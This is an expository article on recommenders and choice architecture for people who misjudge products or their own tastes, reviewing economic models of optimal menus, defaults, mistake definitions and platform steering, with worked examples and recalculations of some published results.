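# Recommenders and choice architecture for people who misjudge products or their own tastes: welfare risks and limits on design

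## How people misjudge products and their own tastes, and why the menu matters

Choice architecture is the way someone selects, orders and describes the options, and sets the defaults, for a person who must choose. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term in 2008, but the practice is much older. Grocers do it when they stock a shelf, and employers do it when they draw up a list of pension funds. Online, recommenders do much of it; these are the algorithms that select or rank the items a person sees. The options a person sees make up the menu, which is usually a tiny part of what is on offer. How well a menu serves people depends on who drew it up and on what the people choosing from it get wrong about the products or about themselves.

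Mikhalishchev (2023), in *Optimal menu when agents make mistakes*, compares two car buyers. One knows that she wants a used minivan but cannot tell a sound one from a "lemon". Her problem is a misperceived attribute, an error about what a product is like, such as its quality or full price. The other is buying her first new car from a dealer who gives her accurate facts about every model, but she has too little experience to know what type of car she would enjoy. Her problem is a misperceived taste, an error about what she herself will want or enjoy.

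Economists have documented people misjudging both products and their own tastes. Some car buyers think fuel costs fall linearly as miles per gallon rise, but those costs depend on gallons per mile. Going from 10 to 20 miles per gallon saves five gallons every hundred miles, twice as much as going from 20 to 40. The usual example of people misjudging their own tastes is gym membership. DellaVigna and Malmendier found in 2006 that people overestimate how often they will go and how likely they are to cancel a membership that renews automatically. Mikhalishchev, who cites both cases, cautions that people who joined a gym to force themselves to exercise might behave the same way without having made a mistake.

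The two errors work differently in Mikhalishchev's model, so they need separate treatment. Each person has a taste *t* and each product a property *v*, both points on the same line. The person's utility from a product is −(*t* − *v*)², which is zero for a perfect match and falls with the square of the distance between *t* and *v*. People choose the product that seems closest to their taste. A person who misperceives attributes sees each product at *v* + *e*, with a separate random error *e* for each product. A person who misperceives her taste sees the products correctly but believes her taste is *t* + *e*, so the same error distorts every comparison.

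Suppose a buyer's true taste is 4 and the two cars on offer are at 3 and 7. The car at 3 gives her a loss of 1, and the car at 7 a loss of 9. If she wrongly believes her taste is 6, or anything else above the midpoint of 5, she buys the car at 7. She also buys it if she knows her taste but misreads the cars as being at 1 and 6, though this mistake comes from two independent misreadings. Each product added to the menu creates another chance of a misreading but doesn't change her error about her own taste. Much of the theory on how many options to offer follows from this difference.

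A recommender introduces a third error, a wrong estimate of the buyer's tastes, which can occur even when the buyer judges both the products and her own tastes correctly. Someone who orders a child's car seat as a present may see advertisements for family cars for weeks. She knows what she likes and could judge a car well enough, but she isn't shown the cars she would like. Neither better product information nor more self-knowledge will correct the platform's estimate.

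### From catalogue to short list

A large shop or video site may hold millions of items, but a phone screen has room for only a handful, so recommenders typically narrow the selection in stages. A fast retrieval step picks a few hundred candidates, such as items that people with similar histories bought or items that resemble those the user has just viewed. A slower model then scores each candidate by predicting the chance of a click, the chance of a purchase or the minutes the user will watch. The operator applies its own rules to the scored list, removing out-of-stock items, spacing out near-duplicates, inserting advertisements and perhaps moving higher-margin items up, before the results appear on the screen in order. An item dropped at the retrieval step never reaches the user, however well it would have suited them, and they have no way of noticing its absence. An AI assistant may shorten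 the list to a single suggestion when it answers a shopping question.

Johnson, Shu and colleagues (2012) argue in *Beyond nudges* that designers cannot present options without influencing choices: "there is no neutral architecture". Every list has an order, and every form has a default, meaning the outcome for people who take no action, even if that outcome is only that they buy nothing. People choose an option more often when it is the default. In the paper's account, recommendation systems can be very useful because they help consumers find products that match their preferences better and with less searching. The same systems also shift choices through details as small as which other products appear beside the recommended one. Some layouts can still be better than others, but a designer cannot defend a layout by claiming that it had no effect.

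Designers differ in their motives and in the information they have. The planner in economic models wants to maximise people's total welfare. Mikhalishchev's planner knows the distribution of tastes and errors across the population but not any particular person's taste; the closest real example is perhaps a public agency that runs an insurance portal. A platform paid per sale or per minute wants commission or advertising revenue. Its interests align with the user's when good matches bring in money, but conflict when the user's errors are profitable. Steering, which means using information about a person to influence which product that person considers, becomes dangerous when there is such a conflict. The managers of a well-meaning platform would like to show people what is good for them, but may have to guess what that is from records of engagement alone, such as clicks, watch time and session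 length.

### When a choice counts as a mistake

Calling a choice a mistake assumes that someone other than the chooser can say what she should have chosen. Economists long avoided this issue by relying on revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. Taken strictly, it implies that someone who unknowingly buys a defective product wanted a defective one. But Bernheim (2016) points out in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that abandoning the assumption invites a circular argument, in which analysts identify mistakes as choices that conflict with a person's true preferences, then infer those preferences from the choices that were not mistakes.

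Bernheim avoids this problem by defining mistakes without referring to true preferences. A choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information available to her, and would have chosen another available option in a setting where she did not misunderstand. His example is an American visitor to London who looks left and steps in front of a bus coming from the right. We can call that step a mistake without a theory of the pedestrian's deeper desires. The second condition is needed because a person can misunderstand the options and still pick the right one by luck.

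Applying the definition requires a benchmark for an option's true value. True value here means what the option is worth to the person by that benchmark, as opposed to what it seems worth at the moment of choice. Researchers use four benchmarks, and the answer can depend on which one they pick.

**The choices of informed people.** If buyers who understand a product avoid it, those who buy it in ignorance have probably erred. But well-informed people may also be richer, healthier or different in their tastes, which would make the comparison misleading. Teaching people about a product and observing how their own choices change avoids that problem, but the lesson may persuade as well as inform. Bernheim describes an experiment with Ambuehl and Lusardi in which participants valued pairs of equivalent investments, one described simply and one that required an understanding of compound interest.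 In his illustration, $10 growing at 6 per cent a day for 15 days is worth the same as a promise of $24 on day 15. The difference between what a person will pay for each investment therefore shows how much that person could lose through confusion. Teaching improved participants' knowledge and moved their valuations in the expected direction, but it did not raise their welfare overall because they responded to the lesson's motivational rhetoric rather than its substance. This standard is also of little use for judging the choice of the new-car buyer, who already has all the facts.

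**Choices in a better frame.** A frame is any feature of the presentation that affects what people choose without affecting what they get. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a criterion for comparing options using choices from many frames. The analyst first discards the frames in which there is evidence that people misunderstand their options. Among the choices that remain, option *x* is better than option *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. If those choices conflict, the criterion does not rank the two options. For example, if someone would sell a pair of football tickets for as little as $50 in one frame but would hold out for $60 in another, the analyst can conclude only that the tickets are worth between $50 and $60 to that person.

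Johnson and colleagues recommend a similar rule of thumb for setting defaults, which is to preset whatever most people pick when they must choose actively, with no default and no time pressure. This approach is least able to rank options when presentation strongly affects choices. If a shopper buys whichever of two kettles appears first, and there is no reason to discard either order, the approach cannot rank the kettles. Ranking them requires evidence for discarding one of the frames, and such evidence is often weaker than it looks. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax, and the study treated purchases made under ordinary tags as mistaken. Bernheim thinks this interpretation is plausible but unproven. The study's survey found that shoppers knew about the tax, and a tag that displays it may make them dwell on giving money to the government.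 The same doubt applies to many findings about hidden prices, the parts of a cost that buyers ignore when they decide.

Still, the ambiguity is sometimes small. Bernheim and two co-authors evaluated default contribution rates for American workplace pensions and found that their conclusions changed surprisingly little with the choice of frame, even though there are very different competing explanations for why people stick with defaults.

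**Later regret or stated preference.** The easiest standard to apply is whether people say they are glad they bought or watched something, since platforms can simply ask them. But regret alone is weak evidence of a mistake, because relying on it favours the later point of view over the earlier one without giving a reason. Bernheim gives the example of a woman who picks a box and finds pears in it. If she says, "I would have been happier with apples", her judgement may only have changed since she chose. If she says she had forgotten that the box held pears and thought it held bananas, she has identified the false belief behind her choice. Happiness ratings are also hard to interpret, because people seem more willing to admit past sadness than present sadness. In pilot surveys that Bernheim ran with Jim Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a seven-point scale,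 but such ratings were common when the question was about some time in the past.

**Objective dominance.** One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept household energy as a fair example, because competing suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs and consumers often fail to pick the one with the lowest final bill. Calling that a mistake assumes only that people would rather pay less for the same thing. Dominance is the most secure of the four standards but also the narrowest, because most menus contain options that are better in some ways and worse in others. Comparing prices can't show, for example, whether a person who chose a film should have chosen a documentary.

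### Is there a true preference to recover?

Infante and his co-authors focus on the larger class of cases in which, unlike with the energy tariffs, choices shift with presentation and no option dominates. In one experiment they discuss, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already held the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. The data don't show which figure is the error, even though the difference looks irrational. On their account, behavioural economists deal with such cases by "purifying" preferences, which means working out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. This treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Infante and his co-authors know of no psychological evidence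 that such an inner agent exists.

They support this point with a thought experiment. Joe eats in a cafeteria where he tends to take whichever dish is at the front of the counter, cream cake or fruit. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows everything about what fruit does for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If this knowledge gives him no decisive reason to choose either dish, he still feels drawn to the one in front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. So a choice that depends on the layout need not involve an error, and Joe may have no preference independent of the layout for a designer to discover.

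The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had criticized, replied in *On the Econ within* (2016). He argued that if Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, an observer can conclude that he would be better off with fruit without imagining a rational agent inside him. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden rejected this argument in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016). They replied that although Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, he might equally have regretted the fruit in the cafeteria if he had brought too little money for cake.

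Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, proposes defining a person's purified preferences as those they would hold after the smallest changes to their beliefs, intentions and desires that would make these coherent with one another. This definition doesn't assume an inner agent. But Beck acknowledges that several sets of changes may be equally small, and that it is unclear why these hypothetical preferences should bear on the actual person's welfare.

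In the best reply, Bernheim agrees that people have no true preferences, in the sense of a ranking already stored in the head, and that they may weigh the same considerations differently in different settings. His framework does not rely on such a ranking. It overrides a choice only on evidence of a misunderstanding, and it allows the remaining choices to conflict. Thoma (2021), in *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics*, likewise argues that the Bernheim and Rangel approach survives Sugden's criticism, provided that economists rethink its normative basis. The dispute continues. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, responds to the same objection by defending a more traditional view, on which welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences.

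Bernheim's reply works best when people misperceive a product's attributes. A buyer who would have rejected a minivan had she known its gearbox was faulty has made a mistake by any account. The reply applies to fewer cases involving tastes. A gym member who expects to go twice a week but goes twice a month has made a forecast that attendance records can show was wrong, so her position is much like the minivan buyer's. Joe has made no such error, because he knows how the cake tastes and what it does to his waistline. If his choice still depends on which dish is at the front, then cake and fruit remain unranked. A cafeteria manager may have good reasons to put the fruit first, but doing so doesn't correct a mistake of Joe's.

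## Models of a well-meaning designer: how many options to offer, and how different

Adding an option to a menu can't harm people who always pick what is best for them, because at worst nobody takes it. But when people make mistakes, an option that suits a few may also attract others it doesn't suit. The planner in the models below cares only about people's welfare and can supply extra options for free, so the only reason to leave one out is that too many people would pick it in error.

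### When fewer options are better

The economist Eytan Sheshinski (2003) argued in *Bounded Rationality and Socially Optimal Limits on Choice in a Self-Selection Model* that a government may do best to limit people's choices, and sometimes to leave them no choice at all. Mikhalishchev credits this line of work to both Sheshinski and James Mirrlees, whose first paper on the subject dates from 1987.

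Sheshinski (2010), in *Limits on Individual Choice*, models choice with the multinomial logit formula. The chance that someone picks an option is proportional to e^(*qu*), where *u* is the option's true value to that person and *q*, which Sheshinski calls the degree of rationality, measures how reliably people choose what is best for them. At *q* = 0, people are equally likely to pick any option. If one of two options is worth one unit more than the other, people pick it 73 per cent of the time at *q* = 1 and 95 per cent of the time at *q* = 3. Adding an option makes each existing option less likely to be chosen. People who value the new option highly gain, while others become less likely to choose what is best for them.

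Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on *q*. In a 2012 lecture, *Socially Desirable Limits on Individual Choice*, Sheshinski showed that the planner should offer only the option with the highest average value across the population when *q* is low enough, and every option that is best for somebody when *q* is high enough. With two possible options, the more people's tastes differ, the lower the *q* at which offering both becomes worthwhile.

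The lecture applies this to the age at which workers may first claim a pension. Some people in poor health ought to stop work early, but others would retire early out of shortsightedness. In one set of calculations, workers consume 20 per cent more than pensioners, and a little over half of the population ought to keep working. The option to retire is then worth offering even if more than 40 per cent of people make the wrong decision. If workers consume 30 per cent more than pensioners, nearly four-fifths ought to keep working, and the option is worth offering only if fewer than about 15 per cent choose wrongly. So a high error rate alone does not justify removing an option, because the planner also has to know how many people the option suits and how much they would lose without it.

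### Two errors, two menus

The logit formula gives each option its own random error, so it describes people who misjudge products. Mikhalishchev asks whether the same advice holds for people who misjudge their own tastes. In the model, tastes and products are points on a line, and a person's loss is the square of the distance between their taste *t* and the product they pick. People choose using a noisy signal, either of each product's position or of their own taste. The planner chooses how many products to offer, up to one per distinct taste, and where on the line to put them.

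Mikhalishchev's first two propositions cover the extremes, where the source of the error makes no difference. If nobody makes mistakes, the planner offers a separate product for each taste (Proposition 1). If errors are infinitely large, people choose at random, and the planner offers a single product at the population's average taste (Proposition 2).

Between the extremes the two errors call for different menus. Propositions 3 and 4 deal with two people whose tastes lie at equal distances on either side of zero, at −|*t*| and +|*t*|, and with errors that are equally likely to take any value between −*b* and +*b*. As long as *b* is no larger than |*t*|, errors are too small to change anyone's choice, and the planner matches both tastes exactly. For larger errors the propositions give these menus:

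- With product errors (Proposition 3), the planner puts the two options at ±(4*b*|*t*| − *b*²)/(3|*t*|) as long as *b* is below 4|*t*|, and offers a single option at zero from there on.
- With taste errors (Proposition 4), the planner puts the two options at ±*t*²/*b*, however large *b* becomes.

A worked case makes the difference easier to see. Let the two tastes be −1 and +1, and let *b* be 1.5.

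If buyers misperceive their tastes and the planner offers options at −1 and +1, a buyer whose taste is +1 chooses the wrong option only when she believes her taste is below 0, the midpoint between the options. That takes an error below −1, which happens one time in six. The option she then chooses is two units from her taste and she loses 4, so her expected loss is 0.67. With a single option at 0, she would lose 1 for certain. The planner can improve on both menus by moving the two options inwards, to about ±0.67. The midpoint stays at 0, so she makes a mistake as often as before, but she then loses 2.78 instead of 4. She loses 0.11 when she chooses correctly, and her expected loss falls to 0.56.

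No rearrangement of this kind makes her choose more accurately. Shifting the midpoint would help one buyer and hurt the other equally, and spreading the options further apart would make each mistake more harmful without changing the error rate. The planner can only make mistakes less harmful, by making the options more alike. Removing an option doesn't help either. When buyers misjudge their own tastes, the planner can always add a copy of an existing product without hurting anyone, so the best menu with an extra slot is at least as good as the best menu without it.

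But the advantage of the second option becomes very small as *b* grows. For tastes of ±1 and *b* above 1, the expected loss is 1 − 1/*b*² with the best pair and 1 with a single option. At *b* = 5, the second option reduces the loss by only 4 per cent. The model doesn't include the effort of reading a longer menu, and even a slight effort could cancel a benefit of that size.

Product errors work differently because each product has its own error. Moving two similar products apart makes buyers less likely to confuse them. Mikhalishchev's formula puts the best pair at ±1.25 when *b* is 1.5, which is farther out than either buyer's taste. Each buyer gets a slightly worse match when she chooses correctly, but she is less likely to end up with the wrong product. According to the formula, the best gap widens until *b* reaches 2, where the options are at ±1.33, then narrows, and the two options merge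 into one at *b* = 4.

### A mismatch in the product-error formula

The formula for product errors doesn't follow from the model's stated choice rule. The equation behind Proposition 3 gives the chance that the two signals swap order, so that the product on the left appears to be to the right of the other. Under the stated rule, however, people choose the product whose signal is nearest to their taste, and they can choose wrongly without any swap. Suppose a buyer whose taste is at +1 sees the product at +1 as being at 2.4 and the product at −1 as being at 0.3. The signals are in the right order, but the wrong product appears nearer to her taste, so she picks it. With options at ±1 and *b* = 1.5, a swap occurs about 6 per cent of the time, while the stated rule leads to a mistake about 11 per cent of the time.

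Recalculating with the stated rule changes the numbers but not the direction of the result. The table gives each buyer's expected loss when *b* is 1.5.

| Menu | Taste errors | Product errors, stated rule | Product errors, published equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One option at 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Options at ±0.67 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Options at ±1 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Options at ±1.18 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
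| Options at ±1.25 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

Under the stated rule the best symmetric pair is at about ±1.18, so spreading the options still helps, and a planner who used the published ±1.25 would lose almost nothing. The stated rule and the published formula differ more on when to stop offering a choice. Among symmetric menus, the stated rule keeps the best pair slightly outside the two tastes until *b* reaches 2|*t*|, when a single option abruptly becomes best. The published formula brings the options together gradually and reaches a single option only at *b* = 4|*t*|. At *b* = 3, a planner who followed the published formula would offer options at ±1 and give each buyer an expected loss of 1.56, compared with 1 from a single option.

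These recalculated figures compare only pairs placed evenly around zero. Mikhalishchev assumed this symmetry in the 2020 working-paper version and noted that, without it, the solution for product errors would be asymmetrical. An uneven pair might therefore do somewhat better.

The table also shows what happens when a planner misdiagnoses the error. Options at ±1.18 are best for buyers who misread products, but if buyers instead misread their own tastes, their expected loss is 0.82, more than double the 0.40 the planner expected. With options at ±0.67, which are best for buyers who misread their tastes, buyers who misread products have an expected loss of 0.67 rather than 0.40.

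### Larger populations and the model's limits

Mikhalishchev also simulated a population with seven distinct tastes, in which those near the middle were the most common. The simulations modeled product errors as logit noise on utility, as in Sheshinski's model, so the mismatch in the two-person equation does not affect them. When errors of either kind were small, the best menu had seven options that matched the seven tastes. The best menu became shorter as product errors grew. With larger taste errors, it still had seven different options, but they were closer to one another and to the average taste.

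The planner facing product errors sometimes filled several slots with identical options, because copies of a popular product raise the chance that people who choose inaccurately will pick it. Mirrlees called this "advertising", and setting a default can serve the same purpose. The model caps the number of options at the number of tastes because the planner could otherwise keep adding copies indefinitely.

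When fewer people shared the most common taste, the planner offered more options to people who misjudged products, and spaced the options further apart for people who misjudged their own tastes. As in Sheshinski's pension example, a planner therefore cannot determine the right number of options from the error rate alone.

The simulations are only suggestive, as Mikhalishchev acknowledges, and the model leaves out several things that could change the advice to designers. It assumes that everyone is equally accurate, but people with extreme tastes may be experts who know both the products and themselves unusually well. It also assumes that errors are independent across products, but pessimistic or risk-averse people may misjudge every product in the same direction. If everyone overrates all the products equally, comparisons between them are unaffected, and the argument for a shorter menu gets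 weaker.

The model also doesn't explain why people err, and people in it choose only once. If people misjudge their tastes because they remember past experiences badly, and they face the same decision repeatedly, a shorter menu might reduce their future mistakes. This would reverse the advice not to cut the number of options for people who misperceive their tastes. Mikhalishchev suggests that the two kinds of error may help explain why large menus deter people in some choice-overload experiments and not in others, but in the model no one leaves without choosing.

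### Regret: the size of a mistake times its probability

Manski and Sheshinski (2024), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, start from a more general framework, which covers any menu and any kind of mistake. They define the regret of a policy as the gap between the welfare people actually get and the welfare they would get if everyone chose what was best for them. If *u*\* is the value of a person's best option, *u*(*i*) the value of option *i* and *P*(*i*) the chance that the person picks it, that person's regret is

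Σ [*u*\* − *u*(*i*)] × *P*(*i*),

summed over all the options. The planner averages this over the population. The buyer who loses 4 one time in six has a regret of 0.67.

So evidence that people choose inconsistently doesn't show that they lose much by it. Manski and Sheshinski illustrate this with an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When an equivalent description mentioned deaths, only 22 per cent chose the certain outcome. But both programmes save 200 people on average, so anyone who cares only about the expected number of survivors has zero regret whichever they pick. Manski and Sheshinski complain that behavioural economists have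 done far more to document mistakes than to measure the resulting losses.

This definition ignores the psychological cause of a mistake, but it is compatible with Mikhalishchev. If a planner already knows how often people will pick each option from a menu, the calculation doesn't depend on why they make mistakes. But the planner is usually considering a menu that people haven't yet faced, so they have to predict how choices would change, and that prediction depends on the cause. Making two products more different reduces mistakes if people misjudge the products, but leaves the number of mistakes unchanged if they misjudge their own tastes.

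Regret is one way to compare free choice with a mandate (a menu of one). If people's choices are unrelated to their tastes, the best mandate does at least as well as free choice. Suppose instead that people choose correctly with probability α and otherwise pick at random. For the buyers at −1 and +1, with a product at each point, free choice has an expected loss of 2(1 − α), so it beats a single compromise product when α exceeds one half.

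A planner can also use limits on the size of people's errors to decide whether to let them choose. If people never misjudge the value of an insurance plan by more than $50, nobody can end up more than $100 worse off than with their best plan, because at most they overrate a worse plan by $50 and underrate the best one by $50. A planner who knows that even the best mandate would leave people on average more than $100 worse off than with their best plans should let them choose.

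A mandate also discards what people know about themselves. Manski and Sheshinski illustrate this with guidelines for doctors, which typically use fewer facts about a patient than the doctor can observe. One American guideline on breast cancer recommends more than routine surveillance if a woman's estimated chance of invasive cancer in the next five years is above 1.7 per cent. If that is the right threshold, a doctor who thinks a patient's risk is 5 per cent when it is really 3 per cent will still make the right decision. A doctor who thinks it is 1.6 per cent when it is 1.8 per cent will make the wrong one, though the patient loses little because the two treatments are almost equally good for her. So the accuracy of people's beliefs can be a poor guide to the quality of their decisions. The planner needs to know how often errors push people across a threshold, and how much they lose as a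 result.

### The best menu does not simply grow as people choose better

As people become more accurate, a planner may need to remove options from the menu as well as add them. Sheshinski's 2012 lecture had a small example of this, which Manski and Sheshinski develop. Three people live on a line at −0.5, 1 and 2, and the planner can open any combination of stores at 0.5, 1 and 1.6. A person's utility falls with the square of the distance to the store, and people choose by the logit formula. The planner should open one store when *q*, the level of rationality, is very low and all three when it is high. In between, the ranking of the possible combinations changes as *q* rises.

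The values of *q* at which Manski and Sheshinski report these changes do not match the store positions they give. Recalculating from the positions gives the following sequence:

- Below a *q* of about 0.16, the planner should open only the store at 1.
- From there to about 0.28, the stores at 0.5 and 1 do best together.
- From 0.28 to about 2.4, the best pair is 0.5 and 1.6.
- Above 2.4, the planner should open all three.

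The corrected figures still support the argument. The middle store, at 1, is the best one to open alone, and it is the safe compromise when people choose almost at random. Once people can tell the stores apart reasonably well, it drops out of the best menu, because two stores nearer the ends serve them better and the middle store mostly draws people away from the one that suits them. When people choose very accurately, the best menu includes the middle store again, because the person living next to it will go there.

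In their January 2026 revision, Manski and Sheshinski conclude that the best menu need not grow steadily as people become more rational. They add that judging many options takes effort, so *q* may fall as the menu grows. If it does, a planner who measures people's accuracy on a short menu and assumes it will hold on a long one will offer too many options.

In practice, a planner doesn't know *q*. In the store example, the planner also needs to know where all three people live, and choices alone may not reveal this. If many people visit the middle store, it may suit them, or they may be choosing carelessly. Manski and Sheshinski are pessimistic about resolving this with choice data, and they criticize colleagues who derive optimal policies from convenient assumptions about preferences. They advise treating the planner, too, as someone with limited knowledge.

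### What to do without the data

Such a planner can use minimax regret. For each policy, the planner calculates the largest amount by which that policy could fall short of the alternative in any situation consistent with the evidence, then picks the policy with the smallest such shortfall. The planner doesn't need to estimate how likely each situation is.

Manski and Sheshinski demonstrate this with data from the Perry Preschool Project, an American experiment in early education. They treat high-school graduation as the only outcome that matters. Of the children who received the preschool programme, 67 per cent graduated, compared with 49 per cent of those who didn't. (The paper prints the second figure as 47 per cent in one place, but its calculations require 49.) If the planner has to pick one policy for everybody, preschool is clearly better. But the experimenters assigned children to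 the two groups, so the results don't show what would happen if parents decided.

If some children graduate only with preschool and others only without it, free choice could raise the graduation rate to as much as 100 per cent, provided parents can tell which is which. If parents consistently choose the wrong option, the rate could fall to 16 per cent, the smallest possible share of children who would graduate either way (0.67 + 0.49 − 1). The graduation rate under the mandate could therefore be up to 33 percentage points lower than under free choice, or up to 51 points higher. Minimax regret favours the mandate because its largest possible shortfall is smaller.

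Now suppose the planner is confident that parents either choose correctly or choose in a way unrelated to what helps their child, which rules out parents systematically picking the worse option. The lowest possible graduation rate under free choice rises to 49 per cent, and the greatest shortfall from free choice drops to 18 points. The minimax-regret recommendation therefore reverses to letting parents choose, although the planner has no new evidence about preschool.

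This sensitivity is a reason to be careful with the method. In this set-up, the experiment's results alone will always favour the mandate, whatever the two graduation rates are, because they leave open the possibility that people reliably choose what is worst for them. Few planners would find that plausible for parents deciding about preschool, but it is more plausible for products whose sellers have worked out which errors are profitable. Minimax regret identifies the assumption about behaviour that the decision depends on, which a researcher could then try to test, but it doesn't settle whether to restrict a menu.

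### Defaults when it is unclear which choices reveal preferences

Manski and Sheshinski assume throughout that people have stable preferences but sometimes fail to act on them. With defaults, it is often unclear which part of a person's behaviour is the failure. Manski and Sheshinski summarize a model of this problem by Goldin and Reck (2022), in which people act as though opting out of the default carried an extra burden. Part of that burden may be real, such as the time and effort of filling in a form, and it lowers the welfare of anyone who opts out. The rest is a mistake, such as exaggerating the effort, which affects whether people opt out but does not lower their welfare if they do. The real share can differ from person to person.

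Suppose an employer is setting the default contribution to a workplace pension. The best rate is 5 per cent of salary for 60 per cent of employees and 8 per cent for the rest. An employee loses $80 at the other group's rate and well over $100 at zero, and everyone behaves as though opting out cost $100. If the default is 5 per cent, nobody opts out, because the employees who would be better off at 8 per cent don't consider $80 worth the trouble. The average loss is $32. If the default is zero, everyone opts out and gets the right rate. The average loss is then the real cost of opting out, which could be anything up to $100.

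The zero default is much worse than the 5 per cent default if opting out really costs $100, but it is ideal if the cost is entirely imaginary, because it pushes everyone to make an active choice, which they do well. The two defaults are equally good when 32 per cent of the apparent cost is real. Johnson and colleagues recommend, as a rule of thumb, presetting the option that most people pick when they must choose actively. An employer who followed this rule would set the 5 per cent default, which is the better one only if more than 32 per cent of the apparent cost is real.

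Employees would behave the same whether the cost was real or imaginary, so the employer can't learn which it is from contribution records. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that estimating how far people's choices depart from their own interests is "one of the central challenges in behavioral public economics", though they do estimate the best defaults for American workplace pensions. An employer with no idea how much of the cost is real could use minimax regret, which means choosing the default with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the alternative. The 5 per cent default can be at most $32 worse than a default of zero, while zero can be up to $68 worse than 5 per cent, so the employer would choose 5 per cent. Evidence that most employees could opt out in a couple of minutes would favour zero instead.

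## Models of a platform paid per sale: when steering helps and when it harms

The planners in the previous models offer or withhold options for people's own good, but a platform that earns a commission on every sale wants people to buy whether or not the purchase suits them. Most economists who studied such platforms assumed that buyers judge products correctly. They concluded that steering helps buyers as long as prices stay the same, because it shows them products they like. In *Steering Fallible Consumers*, Heidhues, Köster and Kőszegi (2023) instead asked what happens when buyers make mistakes and the platform has information about those mistakes.

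### One offer and three kinds of information

In their model, a platform has many products that look alike in advance and shows the buyer exactly one, which she can buy or refuse. Prices are fixed. A product's true value *v* is what it is worth to her minus its price, so *v* is negative if the product isn't worth the money. She sees only a signal *w* = *v* + *m*, where *m* is her mistake, positive if she overrates the product and negative if she underrates it. She forms a perceived value that rises with *w*, and she buys if that value is at least zero. Each product has its own *m*, unrelated to its *v*.

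The buyer never asks why the platform chose this product for her. She may also make ordinary errors of judgement, such as expecting her current excitement about a gadget to last.

The platform earns the same commission whatever it sells, so it uses its information to show the consumer the product she is most likely to buy. Under value-based steering, it has information about *v*. A site might recommend the medically best treatment for a condition she has been reading about. Under mistake-based steering, it has information about *m*, and might offer a credit card with complicated fees to someone whose messages show that she is bad with money. Under perceived-value-based steering, it knows something about how good a product will look to her but can't separate *v* from *m*. It might offer theatre tickets to someone who has bought the play in print.

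Whether steering helps a buyer depends on how well she chooses without it. Suppose the platform shows her products at random. Heidhues and colleagues say she "buys reasonably" if the products she buys have a positive true value on average, and "refrains reasonably" if those she refuses have a negative true value on average. Every buyer does at least one, because the products she buys are better on average than those she refuses.

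In this example, the buyer accepts her signal at face value, so a product's perceived value is *w*. Her mistakes follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. True values are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the table compares three possible averages for them.

| | Average product worth −2 | Average product worth 0 | Average product worth 2 |
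|---|---|---|---|
| Share of random offers she buys | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Average true value of what she buys | −0.68 | 0.56 | 2.11 |
| Average true value of what she refuses | −2.11 | −0.56 | 0.68 |
| Gain or loss per random offer | −0.05 | 0.28 | 1.95 |
| Gain or loss per offer under very strong mistake-based steering | close to −2 | close to 0 | close to 2 |

If the average product is worth −2 to her, she refrains reasonably but doesn't buy reasonably. She makes bad purchases, but so few that she loses only 0.05 per offer. This case may be the usual one online, since most products aren't worth their price to any given person. If the average product is worth 0, she both buys and refrains reasonably. If it is worth 2, she buys reasonably but refuses too many products.

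### What the information does to her

Suppose the average product is worth −2 and the platform knows her mistakes exactly. If it shows her a product she overrates by 2, she buys half the time and her expected loss per offer rises from 0.05 to 0.60. The loss is 1.44 if she overrates the product by 3, and 1.90 if she overrates it by 4. She overrates only about one product in 30,000 by 4 or more, but a large marketplace has more products than that. Because *m* is unrelated to *v*, the products she overrates by 4 are still worth −2 on average, and she buys them nearly every time the platform offers them.

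This is the logic of Proposition 4. Mistake-based steering of any strength harms a buyer who doesn't buy reasonably, and strong mistake-based steering harms anyone who refrains reasonably. But weak steering can help. When the average product is worth 0, a platform that avoids only the products the buyer underrates by more than 0.7 raises her gain from 0.28 to 0.31, because she turns down fewer good products. If the platform instead shows only products she overrates by at least 1, her gain falls to 0.14, and if it shows only those she overrates by at least 2, her gain falls to 0.03.

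A buyer who refuses too much gains from mistake-based steering of any strength. Heidhues and colleagues suggest life insurance as an example. They cite research indicating that people of working age buy too little of it, and that brokers push policies designed to look more attractive without being worth more. A broker who exploits the customer's misjudgement may leave the family better off than an honest broker who fails to make the sale. But a high enough price would cancel the benefit of being insured, and the same research found brokers steering customers towards overpriced policies.

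Value-based steering is safer, but it can still harm the buyer. Strong steering always helps, because the platform then shows only products of high value (Proposition 3). Steering of any strength also helps if the buyer buys reasonably. If she doesn't, a weak filter hurts her. When the average product is worth −2 and the platform removes everything worth less than −1.5, her loss doubles to about 0.11. She would have refused most of the removed products anyway, and now she sees more of the mediocre ones that she sometimes buys by mistake. She gains slightly only if the platform removes those too, for example by raising the cutoff to −0.5. A platform that learns more about her true values may therefore make her worse off before it makes her better off.

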